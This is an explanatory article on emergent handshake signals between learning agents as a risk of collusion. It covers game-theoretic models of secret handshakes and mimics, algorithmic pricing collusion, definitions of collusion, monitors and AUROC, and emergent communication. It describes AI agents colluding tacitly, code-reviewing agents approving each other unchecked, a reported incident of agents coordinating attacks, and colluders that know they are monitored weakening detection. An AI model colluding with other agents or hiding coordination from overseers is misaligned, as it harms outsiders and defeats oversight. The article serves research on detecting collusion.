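# Emergent Handshake Conventions Between Learning Agents as a Collusion Risk

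## What is a handshake convention, and when is it collusion?

A handshake convention is an arbitrary signal or opening sequence of moves by which agents recognise one another and then cooperate, while treating everyone else differently. The idea began in game theory as a puzzle about evolving populations. It now matters in practice because firms let learning programs set prices, bid in auctions, write code and check one another's work. If two such programs come to share a signal that nobody gave them, they may favour each other in ways that harm a customer, a competitor, or the person who relies on one of them to check the other.

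### Agents, rewards and the prisoner's dilemma

In this literature, an agent is a program that observes something, acts, and observes the result. Its policy is the rule that links observations to actions. A learning agent adjusts its policy in response to reward, a number that scores the results, so that it takes actions with good results more often and actions with bad results less often. No one has to write the final policy, and a policy stored in a large neural network is hard to read. Agents can therefore use a signal without their developers' knowledge.

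Most of the theory uses one small game, the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and their points depend on both choices:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 points each | agent 0, partner 5 |
| **Agent defects** | agent 5, partner 0 | 1 point each |

In a single round, defecting earns more points whatever the partner does (5 rather than 3 if the partner cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if the partner defects), so two self-interested players get 1 point each when they could have had 3 each. These numbers are conventional, and others would also make the game a dilemma if they kept the same order and steady cooperation (3 a round) still beat taking turns exploiting each other (an average of 2.5).

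When the same two players meet for many rounds, each can base its next move on what the other has done. The best-known policy of this kind, tit for tat, cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each over ten rounds without needing a signal.

### The three parts of a handshake

A handshake needs a signal, a partner able to recognise it, and a policy that depends on whether the partner gives it. Without such a policy, the signal doesn't affect how the agents behave.

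The simplest example uses the game's own moves. An agent cooperates in round one and defects in round two, whatever its partner does. If the partner made the same two moves, the agent cooperates from round three on. Otherwise, it defects for the rest of the match. The totals over ten rounds are as follows.

| Partner | Partner's first two moves | Handshaking agent | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another handshaking agent | cooperate, defect | 28 | 28 |
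| Tit for tat | cooperate, cooperate | 16 | 11 |
| Always cooperates | cooperate, cooperate | 48 | 3 |
| Always defects | defect, defect | 9 | 14 |

Two handshaking agents lose 2 points each because they signal by both defecting in round two. A handshaking agent loses more by being strict when it meets tit for tat, which would have been a good partner. It gives up that cooperation and ends with 16 points when it could have had 30.

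In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) simulated every pair of 164 strategies for the repeated game in small populations where higher-scoring players leave more copies, and estimated how often each strategy took over. Two of the strategies, "Handshake" and "Collective Strategy", use this cooperate-defect opening. Collective Strategy stops cooperating for good if a partner that gave the same opening later defects, while Handshake keeps cooperating regardless. A mimic, an agent that gives the signal and then exploits whoever trusts it, would therefore score 44 points against Handshake in ten rounds but only 16 against Collective Strategy, compared with the 28 it could have earned by cooperating after the signal.

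Handshakes can also arise in cooperative games, not only in dilemmas. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, describe one in Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook together. One player puts a plate down in an odd place. A partner trained with it picks the plate up, while any other partner carries on fetching onions. If the plate stays where it is, the first player sabotages the meal. An agent with a handshake does well in self-play, where it plays with copies of itself or with the partners it trained with. It does badly in cross-play, where its partners trained separately, even when its way of cooking would have suited them.

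The term "convention" goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, whose book *Convention* (1969) asked how people solve problems that have several equally good answers. When a telephone call drops, it matters little who calls back, as long as exactly one person does. Each person follows the custom because they expect the other to, and the opposite custom would work as well. Sarkar and colleagues also treat a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. The signal in a handshake fits this definition exactly, since defect-cooperate would sort partners as well as cooperate-defect does. The treatment of strangers fits less well. Lewis's callers have no reason to punish someone who follows another custom, whereas the cook in Overcooked ruins the meal when its partner does.

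Game theorists also consider how much sending a signal reduces the sender's payoff. Cheap talk is communication that does not reduce it, binds nobody and cannot be verified, such as the message "I am one of you" sent before the game starts. In a single prisoner's dilemma between rational players, standard theory predicts that both ignore such messages and defect. The cooperate-defect opening is a little different because the sender gives up 2 points, though a mimic can do the same. Evolutionary theory tries to explain why either kind of signal would ever make self-interested agents cooperate.

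### What a handshake is often confused with

A handshake may carry a single bit of information, whether the other agent is a partner. Steganography hides a message, possibly a long one, inside an innocent-looking text so that an observer does not suspect that a message exists. The plate in Overcooked is in full view but means nothing to an outsider. Agents might combine the two by recognising each other through an open signal and then passing hidden messages, but handshakes and steganography call for different evidence. *Emergent Covert Signaling in Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) argues that researchers conflate steganography, convention formation, strategic ambiguity and deceptive coordination, although each needs its own tests and remedies.

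Tacit collusion is harder to distinguish from a handshake. The standard case comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), which had two simulated sellers set prices repeatedly. Each seller was a Q-learning program with a table that estimated the long-run profit from each of 15 prices in each of 225 situations, where a situation was the pair of prices charged in the previous period. After every period, the program updated one cell of the table using the profit it had just made. It chose prices at random early on, and later it chose the price with the highest estimated profit more and more often. The programs could not communicate and were not instructed to collude.

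To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues placed the average profit on a scale between competition and monopoly:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A Δ of zero means full competition, and a Δ of one means that the sellers earn what a monopolist would. Across the range of learning settings, Δ was between 0.7 and 0.9. High prices alone might have meant that the programs had failed to learn, so the economists forced one seller to undercut the other for a single period. The rival cut its price in response, and both prices returned to the old level, in most cases within five to seven periods. The price cut lost money for the seller that made it in more than 95 percent of cases. When the programs had no memory of past prices, and so could not punish a price cut, profits fell close to the competitive level.

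These sellers have a convention in Lewis's sense, since the prices each pair settled on depended on chance events in its history. They have no handshake, because neither program uses an opening signal to tell partners from strangers. Each responds to the last price it saw, and would respond the same way to a stranger that charged that price. Still, play and signaling are hard to separate. In the cooperate-defect opening, the second move is both a move in the game and a message. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers that arise when AI systems interact, warns that the usual distinction between explicit and tacit collusion may not hold for agents that communicate very differently from humans.

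Tacit collusion has also appeared outside simulations of simple programs. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that pricing agents built on language models also reach prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites evidence that margins at German petrol stations rose once both firms in a local duopoly had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Differences between the agents seem to weaken the effect. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) predicts that collusion is harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other, because the impatient one gains more from a quick price cut. High prices are therefore poor evidence of a handshake, since they can arise without one.

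A signal that designers agreed on in advance can be confused with an emergent handshake because it may have all three of the same parts. A password between two programs does, and Collective Strategy was also deliberately designed. An overseer, the person or organisation responsible for the agents, can find a designed signal in the source code or the specification. Knight and colleagues also bred strategies by simulated evolution, and one of these came to open with cooperate, cooperate, defect and to cooperate with partners that did the same. Nobody had put that rule in, so an overseer could not have looked it up in any document. Either kind of signal can serve a cartel, so a signal's origin does not settle whether the cooperation is legitimate.

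### When cooperation becomes collusion

Two hospital delivery robots might learn in training to flash a light twice when they meet in a narrow corridor. If both flash, one pulls aside. If either robot meets someone who doesn't flash, it falls back on a slow, cautious routine. This is a handshake, and nobody has reason to object to it, because the hospital's managers wanted quick deliveries without crashes and a visitor in the corridor loses nothing.

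Suppose two agents bid in a series of auctions, each for a different buyer. Every item is worth 100 to either buyer, and the seller will accept anything from 60. If the agents competed, they would push the price close to 100. Instead, they have come to recognise each other by a meaningless pattern in their opening bids. When they do, one drops out, and they swap roles in the next auction. Each item sells for about 60, so the seller gets about 40 less than under competition. The signal, recognition and conditional policy are the same as in the corridor, but here the agents cooperate at the expense of someone outside the pair.

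In the prisoner's dilemma, the same behavior can be both cooperation and collusion. In the story behind the name, two suspects cooperate with each other by keeping silent, which the prosecutor would call collusion.

*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) defines collusion by comparing two joint policies, π and π′, for a group that contains colluders and victims. π′ is collusive relative to π if every colluder expects a higher payoff under π′ and every victim expects a lower one. The definition doesn't require secrecy or intent, because the harm is the same without them. The seller in the example loses 40 even if every bid is public. Leaving out both requirements seems right for learning agents, since it is doubtful that intent applies to them anyway. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025), by contrast, includes secrecy in its definition.

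Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, object that the payoff comparison assumes too much. It is unclear whether a language model has stable preferences, and the harm may fall on someone who is not a player. They cite a 2026 incident in which agents under test at OpenAI coordinated attacks on the company Hugging Face, which was outside the game, and no agent was worse off. They therefore let an external party, such as the platform's operator, decide which actions are harmful, and they count a group as colluding when its members have communicated and then take those actions. Watching one another's past moves counts as communication. Ideally they would also require that the communication caused the harm, but checking this requires rerunning events with the messages removed, which is often impossible.

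Agents can also collude without harming outsiders. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing groups of cooperating agents, defines collusion as a coalition steering the system away from the objective its designers set. Two code-reviewing agents that approve each other's work without checking it would fit this definition, even if no faulty program has yet harmed a user. Together, these definitions give a usable test. Cooperation is collusion if it harms a third party or defeats what the overseer intended. A bidding ring is therefore collusion even when a buyer is delighted that his agent joined it, because the ring harms the seller.

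The test leaves room for dispute, mostly about which baseline to use. If the hospital's robots give way only to their own brand and hold up a competitor's, the competitor is worse off than under equal treatment, but perhaps no worse off than before the robots learned to cooperate. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, call the general difficulty of telling collusion from useful coordination the boundary problem, and they warn that penalizing every form of coordination would also deter the useful kind. When a detector finds a handshake, someone therefore still has to determine whom it harms.

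### Reading a monitor's results

Overseers seldom have time to study each agent, so they use a monitor, which is a program, often a language model, that scores how suspicious each agent seems. They choose a threshold and investigate the agents that score above it. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent agents that the monitor flags. Even a low rate can produce many false alarms when colluders are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 agents collude. A monitor that catches 9 of them with a false-positive rate of 1 percent will also flag about 100 innocent agents, so more than 90 percent of its alarms will be wrong.

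The number of colluders a monitor catches and the number of false alarms it raises both depend on the threshold, so researchers often report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not. AUROC is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen colluder above a randomly chosen innocent agent. Suppose two colluders score 0.9 and 0.6, and three innocent agents score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The colluder has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a colluder and an innocent agent, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means that every colluder scores above every innocent agent.

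A high AUROC means that a good threshold exists, but the overseer still has to find it. Rose and colleagues mention a follow-up study of their detectors in which the colluding agents knew they were being monitored. The detectors still ranked colluders above innocent agents about as well as before, but the share of colluders they caught at a threshold fixed beforehand could drop sharply.

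## Why would a meaningless signal make self-interested agents cooperate?

Rational players ignore cheap talk in a single prisoner's dilemma because a sender who plans to defect may as well send the message too. Evolutionary game theory gives a different answer because it doesn't assume that anyone reasons this way. Its models randomly pair members of a population, each with a fixed strategy, and strategies that score well become more common. A signal can then spread if the first few agents to use it outscore the rest, even if none of them understands why.

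This kind of evolution doesn't require genes, since people imitate success and some forms of learning follow similar mathematics. *Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues) discusses a simple learner that keeps a weight for each action, chooses actions in proportion to their weights, and adds each payoff to the weight of the action that earned it. When all the players learn this way, their behavior comes to approximate a version of the replicator dynamics, the standard equation for how strategies spread through a population. Neural networks learn by more complicated rules, so the evolutionary results suggest what such agents might learn but don't prove it.

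### Robson's secret handshake

A population can get stuck in a poor habit. Suppose two agents each choose A or B. If both choose A they get 2 points each, if both choose B they get 1 each, and if they differ they get nothing. When everyone plays B, a lone agent that tries A gets 0 instead of 1, so the habit survives even though everyone would be better off with A.

Biologists describe such a habit as an evolutionarily stable strategy, a term that John Maynard Smith and George Price made popular in 1973. Write E(X, Y) for the payoff of an agent playing X against one playing Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the definition: a strategy S is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy M, either

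- E(S, S) > E(M, S), or
- E(S, S) = E(M, S) and E(S, M) > E(M, M).

A rare newcomer almost always meets S, so the first condition means it does worse than the residents in nearly all its matches. If newcomers and residents tie in those matches, the outcome depends on the few matches against newcomers, where the second condition requires S to do better. Always playing A and always playing B both pass the test.

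The economist Arthur Robson showed in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990) how a costless signal eliminates the lower-earning of the two stable strategies. At first, everyone plays B and nobody signals. Then a mutant appears that sends a signal, plays A with any partner that also sends it, and plays B with everyone else. Against the old population it earns 1, the same as everyone else, so it is at no disadvantage while rare. Once there is a second mutant, the two sometimes meet and earn 2 each. Playing B without signaling is no longer evolutionarily stable, because it does no better than the mutant against the old population and earns only 1 against a mutant, while two mutants earn 2 each together. The mutants spread until everyone plays A. Robson called the signal a "secret handshake", and the same method works against any evolutionarily stable strategy that earns less than another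 one.

The argument depends on the signal being new. Schlag (1993), in *Cheap Talk and Evolutionary Dynamics*, points out that Robson assumes mutants recognize each other while the rest of the population can tell them apart only by how they play. If some residents already sent the signal while playing B, a mutant would answer them with A and get nothing. Residents might also react to an unfamiliar signal in a way that hurts the sender. Schlag's answer to this second problem is that selection doesn't affect how agents would react to a signal nobody sends, so their reactions drift and may eventually become ones a mutant can use.

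His proof covers only games in which both players always get the same payoff. Even in those games, a population with three or more actions can settle into a poor pattern that uses every signal, leaving none for mutants.

### A handshake over 200 rounds

Cooperation is harder to achieve in the prisoner's dilemma because mutual cooperation is not evolutionarily stable in a single round. Robson concluded that signalers could cooperate only temporarily in the single-round game. But when the same players meet repeatedly, his argument seemed to imply that they would inevitably cooperate in the end.

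A handshake needs little to get started, as this example shows. Matches last 200 rounds, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. As in the earlier ten-round example, handshakers cooperate in the first round, defect in the second, and then cooperate only with a partner that opened the same way. All other agents always defect.

| Match | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two handshakers | 3 + 1 + (198 × 3) = 598 | 598 |
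| Handshaker and constant defector | 0 + 1 + (198 × 1) = 199 | 5 + 1 + (198 × 1) = 204 |
| Two constant defectors | 200 × 1 = 200 | 200 |

Let p be the share of handshakers in a large population. The average scores are:

handshaker: 598p + 199(1 − p) = 199 + 399p

constant defector: 204p + 200(1 − p) = 200 + 4p

The handshaker does better when 395p > 1, so p must exceed 1/395, or about 0.25 percent. In a population of 100,000, roughly 250 handshakers are enough, and above that number their advantage grows as they become more common.

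By the strict definition, constant defection is still evolutionarily stable here, because a lone handshaker loses a point by cooperating in round one and scores 199 to a defector's 200. A free message sent before the match would avoid that loss, and handshakers would then outscore defectors at any positive share of the population. Even without such a message, the loss is small enough for chance to overcome. In a population of 100, two handshakers are enough. Each has a 1 in 99 chance of being matched with the other, and the extra 399 points from that match are worth about 4 points on average, which outweighs the one point lost in the opening round.

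The handshake only partly explains this result, though. Tit for tat, which has no signal, scores 600 with itself and 199 against a constant defector, and by the same calculation it outscores defectors once its share of the population exceeds 1/397. Over 200 rounds, plain reciprocity therefore invades a population of defectors just as easily. The two strategies differ in how they treat other cooperative agents. Against a partner that cooperates unconditionally, a handshaker earns 998 points and tit for tat earns 600, so handshakers do well where there are such partners to exploit. Against tit for tat, however, a handshaker earns only 206, while two tit-for-tat players earn 600 each, so handshakers would have to make up almost half of a tit-for-tat population to outscore the residents. A handshake of this kind can therefore enter a population that is doing badly much more easily than one that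 already cooperates.

### The mimic

As handshakers become common, there is more to gain from fooling them. A mimic could give the opening and defect from round three on. If the handshaker retaliates from the next round, as Collective Strategy does, the mimic collects 3 + 1 + 5 = 9 points in the first three rounds and 1 point in each of the remaining 197. Its total is 206, far below the 598 it would have earned by cooperating after the opening.

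A mimic does better if it cooperates until round 200 and defects only then. It scores 600, because the handshaker has no round left in which to retaliate. Once such mimics are common, agents score more by defecting in round 199, then in round 198, and so on back to round three. This problem arises only if the agents can tell when the match will end. Suppose instead that each round leads to another with probability δ. Defecting gains 2 points now (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so defecting raises an agent's expected score only if δ is below one half, meaning that the agents will probably not meet again.

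If exactly one round follows the handshake, retaliation is impossible. A mimic earns 5 in that round where an honest handshaker would earn 3, and the convention unravels. Suppose the signal is a free message before a single round, with a share h of handshakers, a share m of mimics, and silent defectors making up the rest. The average scores are then:

handshaker: 1 + 2h − m

mimic: 1 + 4h

silent defector: 1

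Mimics outscore handshakers whenever there are any handshakers. At first, handshakers still outscore silent defectors, but only while there are fewer than two mimics per handshaker. Eventually the handshakers die out and everyone defects. Mimics and silent defectors then earn the same, so some agents may keep sending the message, but agents can no longer use it to tell partners from strangers.

The same problem arises in biology with the green-beard effect. In 1964, W. D. Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carriers a visible mark, lets them recognize it in others, and makes them help whoever has it. Richard Dawkins later used a green beard as the example of such a mark. The gene's three effects correspond to the signal, the recognition and the conditional policy of a handshake. The scheme fails if a mutant can grow the beard without helping. In real organisms, chemistry sometimes rules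 this out. *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2007) cites a social amoeba in which one gene makes cells stick to other cells that have it. The stickiness is both the mark and the help, so no cell can have one without the other. Nothing similar forces a program that sends a signal to cooperate afterwards.

### Cycles, and the value of having many signals

Once mimics have ruined one signal, the population returns to defecting, but a mutant with a different signal can then restart cooperation. Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied the resulting cycle, in which handshakers replace defectors, mimics replace handshakers, and handshakers with a new signal replace the mimics. They found that as mutations become extremely rare, the population cooperates half the time on average. One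 would expect this if useful mimics and useful new signals appeared about equally often and each took over soon after appearing. In the 2001 journal version, they state the result more cautiously, as cooperation for "a positive fraction of the time".

Simulations with more frequent mutations sometimes produced long periods of cooperation. Cooperation was generally more common when its reward was much larger than the reward for mutual defection and when exploiting a partner added little to it. In some cases, however, a larger reward for exploitation increased cooperation, so raising that reward is not a reliable way to break up a handshake.

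The outcome of this race depends on how many signals there are. Traulsen and Nowak worked out a version in which agents carry one of K tags and interact only with others that have the same tag. A cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, while a defector gives nothing. When two types share a tag, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and the defector has the advantage. When a cooperator with a different tag arrives among defectors, it has the advantage, since it can gain from its own kind and loses nothing to the rest. A defector that changes type at random is K − 1 times as likely to become a cooperator with a new tag as a cooperator with the old one. Weighing the two kinds of contest accordingly, Traulsen and Nowak found that cooperators are more common than defectors, averaged over time, if

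b/c > (K + 1)/(K − 1).

With two tags, the benefit must be more than three times the cost. A ratio of about 1.22 is enough with 10 tags, and about 1.02 with 100. No single convention lasts, but cooperators find new tags quickly enough to stay ahead most of the time.

The formula assumes that mutations are rare, that differences in payoff only weakly affect who copies whom, and that an agent can change its tag and its behavior in one step. Traulsen and Nowak consider the last assumption reasonable for people, since someone whose club has filled with cheats may start a new one and cooperate there at once. It is much less plausible for genes. If tag and behavior mutate separately, cooperation requires an enormous benefit relative to its cost. It is unclear which case learning programs resemble more. A program that must discover a new signal and a new response separately by chance is closer to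 the genetic case, while one that can work out a plan and propose it to a partner is closer to the human one.

In *Co-evolution of pre-play signaling and cooperation*, Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms (2011) reached a similar result for signals that agents send before they play. In their model, everyone in a small population plays everyone else. One agent then compares itself with another chosen at random, and the better the other has done, the more likely the agent is to copy it. The signals have no meaning at the start, and agents can evolve any reaction to them. They calculated how much time the population spends in each state and found that more signals mean more cooperation. Huttegger and colleagues explain that a small population with many signals may spend most of its time cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, even though mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium (the only outcome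 in which neither player would gain by changing its own action).

Population size matters because a new handshake needs a signal that no defector is using yet. In a small population with few mutations, most signals are unused at any time. In a very large one, every possible signal may always have a few defectors using it, and Traulsen and Nowak note that new cooperators then have no defector-free signal to start with.

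### When cooperation is already an equilibrium

Handshakes can establish cooperation much more easily in the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. In one common version, each gets 5 points if both hunt stag (cooperate) and 1 if both hunt hares (defect). If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 3. A mimic that persuaded its partner to cooperate would earn 3 by defecting and 5 by cooperating, so it has no reason to cheat. The only difficulty is getting cooperation started, because without signals, cooperators outscore defectors only once they make up more than a third of the population. With a new and costless signal, signalers outscore defectors at any positive share of the population, since they hunt stag with each other and hares with everyone else.

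The game theorist Robert Aumann doubted that talk could help even in this game. A hare hunter also does better when its partner goes for the stag (3 points instead of 1), so it too would promise to cooperate, and the promise carries no information. Skyrms (2002), in *Signals, Evolution and the Explanatory Power of Transient Information*, found that costless signals nevertheless greatly change an evolving population's basins of attraction, the sets of starting points that lead to each equilibrium.

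Signals can carry information for a while. Early on, agents that send one signal may happen to cooperate slightly more often than others. Strategies that cooperate in response to that signal then do well and spread. Once everyone cooperates with everyone, the signal no longer predicts behavior, although the population might never have reached universal cooperation without it. An overseer who studied only the finished agents could therefore miss the signal's role in their training. Skyrms also found new equilibria in which several types of agent coexist and the signals remain informative.

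*The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) compares the two games in a simulation of 1,800 agents. Each agent chose one of 100 signals, each with a fixed cost of between 0 and 0.5 points. Once per generation, agents met a random partner, saw its signal and then acted. In the stag hunt, nearly all of them came to cooperate, and they settled on a narrow range of low-cost signals. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as above (5, 3, 1 and 0), cooperation survived but defection was more common. In most matches, one agent exploited the other, and mutual cooperation was comparatively rare. The popular signals kept changing because each one that attracted cooperation also attracted exploitation.

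These agents responded only to their partner's signal, not their own, so an agent could cooperate with a group it didn't belong to. This is looser than a handshake and probably easier to exploit. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose substantially when Abolhasani and colleagues placed the agents on a grid where they played and reproduced only among neighbors, because agents that treated a signal the same way then met more often.

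### Where the theory predicts handshakes

The threshold in the 200-round example follows a general rule. Let L be how much less a handshaker scores than a defector when playing against a defector, and let G be how much more it scores when playing against a handshaker. In a large population, handshakers outscore defectors on average once their share exceeds L/(L + G). In the example, L is 1 (200 − 199) and G is 394 (598 − 204), which again gives a threshold of 1/395.

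Repeated contact raises G. With the same opening and payoffs, the threshold for a match of n rounds is 1/(2n − 5). Handshakers must make up a third of the population if matches last four rounds, a fifteenth if they last ten, and about one agent in 2,000 if they last a thousand. In three-round matches, the handshake is never advantageous, even without mimics. Longer contact also makes retaliation an effective deterrent, provided that the agents can't foresee the last round.

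A signal that lowers the sender's score raises L. If the sender lost an extra 20 points per match, the threshold in the 200-round game would rise from 1/395 to 21/395, or about 5 percent. This loss would mostly keep the convention from getting started, because an arbitrary handshake takes as many points from a mimic as from an honest partner. Skyrms's *Cheap Talk* (2003) recounts the argument of the economist Michael Spence and the biologist Amotz Zahavi that signals are believable when they are too hard to fake, like a difficult degree or an antelope's high leap. Those signals, unlike the handshake, are harder for a weak student or a slow antelope to produce.

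Agents that exchange text have plenty of possible signals. Four lowercase letters allow 456,976, far more than the 100 tags at which Traulsen and Nowak's condition becomes almost trivial. Mimics are a more serious obstacle, at least in short encounters, where two mimics for every handshaker are enough to cancel the advantage over silent defectors. Mimics could evolve, or an overseer could add them as decoy partners that give the signal and then defect. In long matches, decoys would have less effect on handshakers that retaliate, because each decoy could exploit its partner for only one round.

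## Do learning agents develop signals that nobody designed?

In the evolutionary models, a mutant starts with both a signal and a response to it. A learning agent has to find both by trial and error, usually while its partner is still learning too. Agents that share a reward often manage this, and the codes they settle on are as arbitrary as the plate in Overcooked. Agents whose interests conflict have had much less success.

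### How reward gives a signal its meaning

The simplest model is a signaling game from Lewis's *Convention*. A sender sees whether it is raining and shows a red or a blue card. A receiver sees only the card and decides whether to bring an umbrella. Both get a point only if the decision suits the weather. Lewis assumed that the players choose their rules rationally. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* recounts how Skyrms replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning.

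*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes the learning using urns. The sender has one urn for rain and one for sun, each holding a red ball and a blue ball. The receiver has one urn for each card, each holding an "umbrella" ball and a "no umbrella" ball. Each agent draws a ball at random and does what it indicates. After a success, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn it drew from.

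At first they succeed half the time. Suppose that on a rainy day the sender happens to draw red and the receiver happens to draw "umbrella". The rain urn now holds two red balls and one blue, and the receiver's red urn holds two umbrella balls and one of the other kind. The next time it rains, their chance of success is

(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 11/18, or about 61 percent.

On a sunny day the chance of success has dropped to 5/12, or about 42 percent, because the sender still shows red half the time and the receiver is now more likely to respond to red with an umbrella. But three in five sunny-day successes will now involve the blue card, so blue tends to become more established as the signal for sun. One lucky draw has tilted the pair toward a code in which red means rain, but a different draw would have tilted it toward the opposite code, which works just as well.

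*Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* cites a proof that with two equally likely states, learners of this kind reach a perfect code with probability 1. They reach one less reliably in larger games. *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* describes simulations in which children learn signals from their parents and good communicators have more children. Many populations got stuck with signals that had more than one meaning, and occasional learning errors helped them escape these poor codes.

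### From urns to neural networks

In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) were among the first to get neural networks to invent codes in more complex tasks. One task came from a riddle about prisoners. Each day a warden takes a randomly chosen prisoner to a room with a light, which the prisoner can switch on or off. The light is the prisoners' only means of communication. The prisoner may also announce that everyone has now been in the room, and the group scores 1 if this is true and −1 if it is false.

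With three prisoners, every learning method that Foerster and colleagues tried found an optimal policy within 5,000 games. From the third day on, the light in the solution they decoded showed whether one or two prisoners had already visited. With four prisoners, agents that learned separately by trial and error did no better than agents with no light. A sender is rewarded for a useful message only if the receiver already interprets it correctly; otherwise, the sender learns to stop sending it.

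Agents found codes more easily with two changes to their training. They all used a single network, and corrections passed from the receiver's network back to the sender's, so the sender learned how each message should have differed. With both changes, agents that could exchange only one bit per step learned a binary code for handwritten digits. Copies of one model resemble the agents that used a single network, which suggests that they would find a common code more easily than unrelated programs would.

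More recent agents have developed signals with less help. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, trained populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents with no central controller and no access to one another's networks. In each round, two random agents saw the same images, and the speaker used one of 100 meaningless symbols to point out an image to the listener. Agents took both roles, and listeners also learned to imitate the speaker's choice of symbol. After about 100,000 rounds per agent, listeners in even the largest population identified the right image 96 percent of the time. Two agents from that population describing the same scene chose the same symbol 92 percent of the time.

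Speakers were much less likely to share a code when half the agents only spoke and the other half only listened. In a task with photographs of celebrities, two of these speakers agreed on a symbol only 14 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent when agents took both roles. The agents still succeeded 89 percent of the time because the listeners had learned each speaker's own code. A group can therefore communicate well without a common code that an outsider could look for.

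A common code also makes it easier for new members to join. In another of the team's experiments, newcomers needed about 10,000 rounds on average to understand a population that had learned without imitation, but fewer than 5,000 when imitation had been strongest and the code was most uniform.

Agents that can choose their partners can also succeed by finding ones whose signaling complements their own. Suppose one type of agent shows red for rain but takes red to mean sun. It will always fail with its own type but do perfectly with a type that shows blue for rain and takes red to mean rain. In *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks* (2022), agents learned both how to signal and whom to interact with, and complementary types like these reliably found each other and avoided their own type. Reward alone was enough to make the agents selective about partners,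 though they were not favoring anyone in the sense that matters for collusion, since every successful exchange benefited both sides.

### Why agents that trained apart miss each other

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game without messages to illustrate that learned conventions are arbitrary. Two agents each pull one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. If they pull the same lever, both get its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers give a reward of 1.0 and one gives 0.9.

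In self-play, a pair soon settles on one of the nine better levers, depending on chance events early in training, and earns 1.0 every time. If an agent from this pair is then matched with one from another training run, the two will have settled on the same lever only one time in nine, so their expected reward is about 0.11. Strangers would do much better with the lever that gives 0.9, because it is the only one they could both identify without having met. Agents trained in self-play never choose it, because the other levers give a higher reward with a familiar partner.

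Other-Play changes the training so that agents can't rely on such accidents. Before each game, it shuffles the labels of equivalent options separately for each agent. If both agents have learned to pull "lever 3", they will now usually be pulling different levers. Formally, self-play looks for the pair of policies π₁ and π₂ with the highest expected reward J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play maximizes

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

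where φ is a random relabeling that leaves the game unchanged and E is the average over all such relabelings. Always pulling a particular 1.0 lever earns 1/9 on this measure, and pulling the 0.9 lever earns 0.9, because no relabeling can confuse it with another lever. When Hu and colleagues ran the experiment, Other-Play agents chose the 0.9 lever both in training and with strangers.

Other-Play removes only conventions that depend on interchangeable options. Suppose two agents each choose one of two identical levers, see each other's choice, and then choose again. If they happen to match the first time, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Shuffling the labels affects neither rule, so one training run may produce agents that repeat and another may produce agents that switch. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open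 Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proved that Other-Play can leave such ties. They added a rule for breaking them consistently, but pointed out that the method was supposed to make agreeing on an arbitrary rule in advance unnecessary. Relabeling also would not remove the cooperate-defect opening as a handshake in the prisoner's dilemma, because cooperating and defecting have different payoffs and so aren't interchangeable.

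### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The team tries to play the cards in each of five colors in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points, and three wrong plays end the game. A player can spend a token from a limited supply to point out all the cards of one color or rank in another player's hand. Good players infer more from a hint than its literal content. For example, they may agree that pointing out a card usually means it is safe to play.

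*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) trained agents in separate runs and then paired the best ten with each other. In *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi*, Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2019) summarize the result as 20 to 22 points in self-play and 0 to 5 when the agents played with each other. One agent used color hints to tell its partner that the fourth card could probably be discarded. Another used different colors to indicate which card to play. The scoring exaggerates the gap somewhat, because any team that made three wrong plays received zero, even if it had already scored points.

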